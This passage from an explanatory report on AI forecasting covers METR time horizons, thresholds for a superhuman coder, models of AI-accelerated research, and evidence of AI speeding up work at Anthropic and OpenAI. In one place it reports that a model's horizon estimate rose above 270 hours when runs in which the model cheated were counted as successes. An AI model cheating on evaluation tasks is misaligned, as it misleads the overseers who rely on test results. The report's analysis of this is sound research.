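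The standard of success differs as well. OpenAI's November figures count only tasks finished without human intervention, but researchers sometimes intervene because they have changed their minds or explained the task badly. METR's tasks have complete instructions from the start and allow no intervention. If over half of the successes in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved an intervention in October, as found in September, the 35% of tasks completed without help would imply a total success rate above 70%.

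Some requests may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate at every length. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.86, that would make the 80% horizon a fifth as long. Impossible requests would also explain why the 80% horizon at OpenAI hardly grew while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

Naam responds in an addendum to this point about impossible tasks, which critics raised, and to two others: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Outsiders can't easily settle the point about Anthropic because the company has not published comparable data.

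Other differences could skew the comparison in either direction. OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out the cases the classifier was unsure about. Researchers may also keep the tasks they expect agents to fail, which would make agents look more capable than they are. But the same report found that researchers delegated more demanding work as the year went on, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

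The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's estimated success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second figure is more relevant to an automated coder, which has to take over the difficult kinds of programming too. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, but such failures of judgement are less relevant to this milestone because a superhuman coder does not have to decide which research is worth doing.

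Even if the gap is as large as Naam calculates, it is not much larger than the one Lifland assumed in April 2025. Multiplying six months of real work by 33 or 41, instead of by 20, gives a required horizon of 16 to 21 years on METR's suite. That is at most about one doubling above ten years and adds three to five months to the worked case. The gap is a bigger problem for Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours on the benchmark, which corresponds to less than eight hours of real work when divided by 33. It is hard to see how an AI that reliably completes only a day's work could replace a company's programmers. The internal data are therefore a better reason to set a high threshold than to stop using the trend.

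### Whether any finite horizon is enough

A forecaster who chooses a threshold still has to recognise when an AI crosses it, and a single horizon estimate could be misleading. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's estimated horizon exceeded 270 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as successes. This is longer than Jurkovic's 250-hour threshold, although that threshold requires an 80% success rate and METR's estimate was for 50%. METR considered none of its three estimates for the model robust, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of existing models in software and research.

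By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had stopped defending any particular threshold. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

The gaps between test tasks and real work are a reason to take this possibility seriously. If METR's suite never requires an AI to work with colleagues or clarify a vague request, the AI could complete self-contained tasks of any length and still lack a skill its company needs. A longer horizon makes such skills more likely, but no length guarantees them.

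Requiring an infinite horizon instead of a finite one can delay a forecast slightly or leave it with no date, depending on the doubling difficulty factor, d. With d at 0.92, the horizon in the worked case becomes infinite in late 2029, only 14 months after it reaches ten years. With a constant doubling time, the horizon never becomes infinite, so the method gives no date. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, because they are much less uncertain about how large the uplift would be once coding is automated than about how long the horizon would be.

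## How do the models turn AI help with research into faster progress?

When AI helps researchers improve software, the next gain in effective compute comes sooner, and so does the next doubling of the time horizon. The improved AI can then help more. The dates calculated so far leave out this feedback. Including it the way Lifland and Jurkovic intended in April 2025 moves the arrival of the superhuman coder in the worked case from spring 2031 to early 2029. In later models, AI's help speeds up progress less, because software improvements get harder to find and researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

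### Why the curve bends upward

The worked case's 4.5-month doubling time and the growth rates in METR's simpler model (2.6-fold a year for computing power and fivefold for software efficiency) together give the increase in effective compute needed to double the horizon. If d is 1, every doubling requires the same increase, and AI assistance changes only how long that increase takes.

Let m be the research speedup multiplier, so that one year of software progress equals m years at the unassisted pace. The growth in computing power is unaffected, and the doubling time becomes

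doubling time = 4.5 months × (ln 2.6 + ln 5) / (ln 2.6 + m × ln 5)

The horizon doubles every 2.8 months when the multiplier m is 2, every 1.6 months when m is 4, and every 0.8 months when m is 8. A constant multiplier would only make the trend steeper. But if m rises as AI improves, each doubling takes less time than the one before, even though each needs the same increase in effective compute. The horizon then grows exponentially with effective compute, but faster than exponentially over calendar time.

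### The April 2025 method and its coding error

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that software accounted for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half. AI assistance multiplied the speed of only the software half, so the overall pace was the average of that multiplier and 1. The multiplier started at about 1.1, meaning that AI already made software progress about 10% faster. It then rose until the superhuman coder arrived, when Lifland's central value was 8.5 and Jurkovic's was 5.5. With Lifland's value, overall progress at that point was 4.75 times as fast as it would have been without AI assistance.

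The forecast also depends on how the multiplier gets from 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the part above 1 to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. If x is the share of the required progress already made, the intended formula was

m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

The code left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, and instead calculated

m = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

Both start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but they differ widely in between.

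| Share of progress made | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Halfway along, overall progress was meant to run 1.43 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it run about twice as fast. Dividing each small piece of the worked case's 73-month wait by the pace at that point and adding up the results gives a wait of 38 months with the error and nearly 48 without it. The error therefore brings the date forward by just over nine months.

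That agrees with the effect on the published forecast. After titotal reported the problem, the AI Futures Project found that fixing it alone moved the model's median by about nine months. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the project fixed everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out and made some smaller changes of its own.

The multiplier fell below 1 in titotal's backcast because the code shrinks the whole multiplier by a constant percentage as the simulation runs backwards. In the intended version, only the part above 1 shrinks, so the multiplier approaches 1 without reaching it.

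Even without the coding error, the old method probably overestimated the speedup from AI's early help with research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, compares the speedups that the old and new models assign to AIs less capable than a superhuman coder. The error explains about half of the difference. The rest comes from the intended formula, which the forecasters now think predicts large speedups too early.

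### Diminishing returns to research

The April method also assumed that improving software never gets harder. If AI doubled the speed of research and then got no better, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says the forecasters made this assumption without noticing it.

The newer model uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let S be software efficiency, R the research effort going into it, and b a number that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then

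growth rate of S = R / S^b

As software efficiency (S) rises, the same research effort makes it grow more slowly, so each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by the same factor, 2^(1/b). Software has kept improving at a steady rate because companies have kept adding researchers and chips.

Permanently doubling research effort therefore gives software only a limited lead. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort has been growing about threefold a year, or doubling every seven and a half months. If AI permanently doubled this effort overnight but never multiplied it further, software progress would run twice as fast at first, but would soon slow down again as the easier improvements ran out. After one year, software would be between five and six months ahead of where it would otherwise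 have been, and after two years about seven months ahead. The lead would never exceed seven and a half months, the time in which effort would have doubled anyway. Under the April method, the lead would grow by 12 months every year, without limit.

AI can speed up progress for longer than that only if its help keeps growing, at a rate that depends on b. METR's simpler model draws b from a range of 0.3 to 1. METR found that fixing b at 0.9 moves the median date for automating 99% of AI research and development from 2032 to 2034.

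### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

Coding uplift passes through two further steps before it affects software progress. The first depends on the share of work that AI can take over. If AI does half of the tasks almost instantly and people divide their time among the rest, the same staff gets twice as much done. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the gain is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, and METR's model uses it for all research labour. The AI Futures Model applies it only to coding, in a version where the remaining tasks limit the gain slightly less. It also discounts parallel labour, so quadrupling the amount of coding labour has only the same effect as doubling its speed.

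The second step is running the experiments. Suppose researchers spend three days writing the code for an experiment, which then runs for seven days on the company's chips. Doubling coding speed cuts the total from 10 days to 8.5, so the company completes 18% more experiments. If coding took no time, each experiment would still take seven days, and the company could complete at most 43% more.

This example is too rigid, because a company with plenty of labour can use its chips better. It can check code more carefully before a run, stop failing runs early, or design smaller experiments. Forecasters therefore combine labour and experiment compute in a formula with an adjustable degree of substitution, ρ:

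experiments completed = (0.3 × labour^ρ + 0.7 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 match the example, and the labour weight is within the range METR considers plausible, 0.12 to 0.35. Setting ρ to −1 reproduces the rigid case in which coding and running take turns. The AI Futures Model's median ρ is −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other and neither can fully replace the other. METR's simpler model sets ρ to zero, which turns the formula into labour^0.3 × compute^0.7. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas, and in it doubling labour always multiplies the result by the same factor.

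The table shows how many times more experiments a company completes when coding gets faster but experiment compute stays fixed.

| Coding speed | Coding and running take turns (ρ = −1) | Slight complements (ρ = −0.155) | Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.18× | 1.22× | 1.23× |
| 10× | 1.37× | 1.84× | 2.00× |
| 100× | 1.42× | 2.92× | 3.98× |
| Unlimited | 1.43× | 10× | no limit |

In all three versions, doubling coding speed makes research much less than twice as fast. It affects the horizon even less, because software is only part of progress. Even in the Cobb–Douglas case, doubling coding speed shortens the horizon's doubling time only from 4.5 months to about 3.9, before accounting for diminishing returns.

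The versions disagree about the effect of very fast coding, which is what the forecasts are about. The AI Futures Project is itself very uncertain about this, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour.

### Research taste

A company short of chips can also make progress by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Model therefore treats research taste separately from coding. It multiplies the number of experiments completed by the average value of each one:

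research effort = research taste × experiments completed

Doubling taste doubles research effort, even if the company gets no more chips. This makes taste far more valuable than coding speed once coding is fast. In the example above, with ρ at −0.155, a hundredfold increase in coding speed raises research effort less than a threefold improvement in taste does.

The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces human researchers as it surpasses them. At first it replaces only the weakest, so the company's average taste rises slowly. The effect becomes large once AI chooses better experiments than most of the staff.

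Once AI does all the research, improvements in its research taste might be enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency, S, multiplies research taste by 2^k. Research effort is then proportional to S^k, and the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(k − b), where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If k is greater than b, progress keeps accelerating until it nears some physical or intellectual limit. If k is smaller, progress slows unless something else grows. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, k was slightly smaller than b, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research would have taken 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster.

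These figures deserve little confidence. Nobody had measured taste itself over several generations of models, so the forecasters estimated how fast AI's taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. They also extrapolated from differences between human researchers to AI far better than any of them, but ideas 50 times as valuable as a typical researcher's may not exist.

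METR's simpler model treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already requires, so it doesn't model the two separately. It also doesn't forecast what happens after AI surpasses the best researchers.

### How tightly does compute limit the speedup?

The argument for a tight limit is that useful experiments need more compute as AI models grow. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it near the size of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute labour for research compute. In their baseline analysis, the two were strong substitutes, more so than in any column of the table. When they allowed for the growing amount of compute that experiments at the largest scale need, labour could hardly replace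 compute at all. If the second result is right, faster coding without more chips would barely speed up progress.

Which of these two estimates to use depends on whether progress requires experiments at the largest scale, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine that from their data. They also had only limited figures on research compute and wages. Both co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

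A shortage of compute could also limit progress after the research is done. According to Cunningham and colleagues, work by Hans Gundlach and others shows that past algorithmic improvements have helped much more at large training scales than at small ones. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers could discover excellent methods that achieve little until the company has enough chips for larger training runs. But companies may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips. If a company's supply stopped growing, it would have a reason to look for methods that work well with the chips it already has.

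METR argues, however, that this dispute matters less for when AI research is automated than for what happens afterwards. In its simulations, the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 before 99% automation, because companies are adding chips quickly too. In simulations that reach that point around 2034, the ratio hardly changes. The table supports METR if labour and compute are only slight complements, but not if coding and running can't happen at the same time. With slight complements, a tenfold increase in coding speed gives 1.84, close to the 2.00 under Cobb–Douglas. The ratio also changes more in the AI Futures Model, which allows AI to take over coding completely.

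The most recent evidence also suggests a looser limit. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI accounted for most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted parts of the published report. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

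If METR's estimate is roughly right, the strictest column in the table is hard to defend. Its ceiling of 1.43 for software would allow overall progress to be only about 1.3 times as fast. AI might have got around that ceiling by helping researchers choose better experiments, but then compute limits progress less than the column implies. The estimate is much weaker evidence about the other two columns, which differ little until coding is more than ten times as fast. With slight complements, each increase in coding speed helps a little less than the last, so a company would not hit a sudden obstacle that an investigation could find in advance.

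### Could the feedback sustain itself?

A stricter test is whether AI's help could keep accelerating progress if a company stopped adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold increase would be a gain of only about 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have required roughly a tenfold increase. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so an average over more than a year probably understates the current figure.

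Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI has to keep needing less compute to run while also becoming able to do more tasks. If AI needs less compute but can't do any new tasks, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it can do more tasks but needs as much compute as before, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. The feedback sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the usual obstacle was the compute needed to run AI, not the range of tasks it could do. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a tight limit on that compute would lower the 49%.

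As long as companies keep adding chips and researchers, any increase in AI's help shortens the wait for the next doubling of the time horizon. This is true even if the feedback fails this test and progress would slow down without those additions.

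## How large is the speedup from AI so far?

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Other published estimates of the speedup from AI range from 4% to twelvefold, partly because they measure different things.

### Coding, research labour and progress

Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers code with AI help. Labour uplift covers everything researchers do, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, so it is smaller than coding uplift if AI helps mainly with code. The acceleration of AI progress is usually smaller still, because progress also depends on chips for experiments and training.

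Cotra estimates how large an uplift to labour AI would have to provide to double the overall pace of progress. If training compute grows as before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for software, so the labour uplift has to be roughly the square of the software speedup, which is 4 to 9 if the speedup is rounded to 2 to 3. The uplift also has to keep growing to sustain the pace, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra guesses that the uplift would need to be about 10 by November.

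The table repeats the calculation with the growth rates from METR's simpler model. It uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same formula. The table leaves out diminishing returns and assumes that experiment compute stays on its old trend.

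| Overall pace of progress | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| 1.7× | 2.1× | 3.9× |
| 1.9× | 2.4× | 5.0× |
| 2.8× | 3.9× | 12× |

The last column depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.55, an overall pace of 1.9 would require a 19-fold labour uplift. Anyone who thinks research depends mostly on compute therefore has reason to doubt that AI alone has doubled the pace of progress.

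### What controlled experiments found

In METR's best-known measurement of AI's effect on coding speed, a randomised trial with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that the developers believed AI had made them faster, which is a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup.

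METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it had estimated speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, but Becker, Rush and colleagues called the data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Many developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helps these developers most. Suppose half of all developers work 1.1 times as fast with AI and the other half three times as fast. If everyone in the second half refuses to take part, the study measures a speedup of 1.1x, although the speedup for the whole group is 1.6x.

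METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. If someone supervises three tasks during the same hour and records an hour for each, work with AI looks three times slower than it was.

METR thinks selection effects make its estimate of the speedup too low. Even a 1.2x uplift for all research labour would speed up overall progress by only about 7%. But the experiment is weak evidence about AI companies in late 2026, whose staff have stronger models and have reorganised their work around agents.

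### What employees report

Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its staff gave a much higher figure, a geometric mean of 4x. The geometric mean limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it doesn't correct the estimate if everyone tends to guess too high.

The survey question can also lead to high answers. A commenter on a Redwood Research post about the survey objects that measuring how much faster people do their current work ignores how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 hours a week on essential work. With AI, that work takes 20 hours, and the engineer spends the other 20 building tools that would have taken 120 hours without AI. The week's output would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the engineer can honestly report a fourfold uplift. But the essential work is only twice as fast, and nobody had thought the extra tools were worth 120 hours of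 work.

METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse response options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. These criticisms do not necessarily apply to the April survey, but the calibration problem does.

By October, Anthropic's employees were reporting that the latest model sped up their own work 12x. They gave their answers through emoji reactions in informal polls, and METR treats the figure as very loose evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since few people who answer 12x would say they are 1,100% more productive.

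Asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI avoids some of these problems. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing frontier AI. The 98% figure assumes that doubling researchers' speed is worth as much as quadrupling their number. A sevenfold speedup is then worth 49 times the staff, so the company could lose 48 of every 49 researchers. The 91% figure follows from Greenblatt's weights.

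When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. On the same assumptions, Tadepalli converts each answer into a labour speedup of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

This is useful evidence that the 12x estimate is too high, but 1.3x understates AI's total speedup because it is measured against an older AI rather than no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the total would be nearly 2x. The question also covers OpenAI, whose researchers may get less from AI than Anthropic's do.

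Anthropic's records of output don't rely on self-reports. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Useful research could therefore have increased much less than code or agent hours.

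### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then investigated why. The investigation ran for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also provided data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the benchmark scores of internal models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

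The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI uses Epoch's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

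To detect an acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which at that ratio implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

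The interval covers statistical noise for one method of analysis. Across other reasonable methods, the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The contents of each index may also matter. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a best guess that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If so, a company that improved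 mainly at agentic coding would seem to accelerate more on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's.

Time horizons fit a speedup of 1.4 better than one of 1.9. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 113 days. At that rate, the 320-minute horizon of Opus 4.5 would have grown to about 34 hours ten months later. Growth 1.4 times as fast would have given about 70 hours, and growth 1.9 times as fast about 176 hours. The best public models reached about one working week, or 40 hours. Since a single model's horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, 40 hours is compatible with 1.4 but fits poorly with 1.9. This poor fit does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, which includes unreleased models and does not measure task length.

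The public models alone could be explained by a single jump from Claude Mythos, a model family larger than Opus, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz considers that explanation hard to maintain once unreleased models are included. But dprkay replotted METR's data and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope keeps adding to progress, while a jump adds to it only once.

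METR also guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to one such factor, reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

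### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

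The reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are not public. METR's staff saw much more evidence than the public index, so their conclusion deserves more weight than the index alone would justify. But the unpublished evidence is not necessarily decisive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it.

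Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, the company put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

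The difference between a speedup of 1.97 and one of 2.03 hardly matters to a forecaster, but it matters to Anthropic. The company's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed if progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, and finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

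### The inference to 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer:

AI-driven acceleration = 1 + AI's share × (overall pace − 1)

With an overall pace of 1.9 and a share of 80%, this comes to 1.72. Dividing the credit multiplicatively instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67.

The figure surprised the forecasters, who had last updated their forecasts less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. By this figure, Anthropic was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

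A result that was so improbable under a model is strong evidence against it only if the result is reliable. METR's range allows for a much smaller effect. If the overall pace is 1.3x and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven acceleration is 1.24x, within the range Greenblatt expected. METR regards both inputs as uncertain, so 1.7x is better treated as the centre of a wide range than as a measurement. The AI Futures Project used the 1.7x estimate to filter its simulations and to build new forecasts of the superhuman AI researcher.

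### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed position within weeks. The main objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives no additional help.

Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic had good reason to add experiment compute. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, chips for testing those ideas become more valuable. In Greenblatt's formula, if AI multiplies research labour by K, it is worth multiplying experiment compute by K too, provided the price of compute and the value of faster progress stay the same. Software progress then becomes K times as fast, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, measured in logarithms.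 Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44% of the acceleration for AI's direct help.

| Overall pace | AI-driven acceleration if AI's share is 44% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.04× | 1.08× |
| 1.4× | 1.18× | 1.32× |
| 1.9× | 1.40× | 1.72× |
| 2.9× | 1.84× | 2.52× |

If this is right, the labour uplift is also much less puzzling. An overall pace of 1.9 requires a fivefold labour uplift if experiment compute stays on trend, but only a 2.4-fold uplift if compute grows in proportion, which is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's survey.

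The argument depends on the cost of extra compute. If a company has a fixed budget for salaries and experiments, the same formula implies that it should keep spending the same share on compute, however productive AI makes its staff. Chips may also get more expensive as a company buys more or diverts them from serving customers. If the cost of an additional chip rises by half with every doubling of experiment compute, the company should add much less compute, and AI's share of the total is 57% instead of 44%.

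Spending figures don't show whether growth in experiment compute explains an acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Steady fourfold annual growth would sustain the old pace of progress, not double it, so experiment compute could explain an acceleration only if it had started to grow faster than before. The total can't be used to tell whether that happened, because it also includes training and customers' use.

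Even if Tadepalli is right about the chips, the whole acceleration could still be an effect of AI in one sense. If Anthropic added the chips because AI had made researchers more productive, it would not have added them without AI. The 44% and the 80% partly measure different things. The smaller share still matters for a forecast, because it implies that further acceleration depends on the supply of chips as well as on better AI.

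Tadepalli also doubts that help from AI decides which company leads. Google DeepMind has released models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although its published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. If that help were decisive, a company with less of it should have found it hard to catch up. This evidence is suggestive at most, because rivals may have stronger models they have not released, as Tadepalli acknowledges.

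A separate objection applies to the period after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Model assumes that further AI research is enough to get from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. People with longer timelines often expect that step to require data from fields outside AI, which could take a long time to collect. METR's estimate is about progress on well-specified tasks, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection is sound, but it does not affect forecasts of automated coding or of the superhuman AI researcher.

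### Faster-falling pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI released data that show a much sharper bend. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability p to the piece of text that comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

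*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses them. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If companies only added compute and didn't change their methods, the decline should slow, because each tenfold increase in compute normally lowers the loss by less than the one before.

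The bend is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about why, because better algorithms, better data and larger training runs all lower the loss, and people or AI could have been responsible for any of them. A sevenfold change in slope also doesn't mean that AI made research seven times faster, because a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research.

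Another possible explanation for the bend does not involve AI speeding up research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model dates from close to the time of the bend, and gw thinks METR should have treated catching up as the default explanation.

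A rough calculation shows that delayed results could produce a bend of the right size. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before February 2026 and would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months after. If research reduced loss steadily by 0.047 a year, but two years of results were delayed until 2026, the fall would be 0.06 in the earlier period and 0.13 in the later one. The calculation doesn't establish that this happened, but if it did, the data would look almost the same with no acceleration in research.

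Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

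The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. A model could then predict text much better but gain less from longer reasoning, and so score lower on benchmarks than its loss would suggest. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

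## What if compute and research staff grow more slowly?

AI companies have multiplied their computing power every year for as long as METR has tracked time horizons, so the measured doubling time may depend on growth that can't last. If horizons grew half as fast from the start of 2029, the superhuman coder would arrive in mid-2033 in the worked case, instead of spring 2031. With d at 0.92, the slowdown wouldn't change the date, because the milestone would already have arrived in autumn 2028.

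### Why the horizon might follow compute

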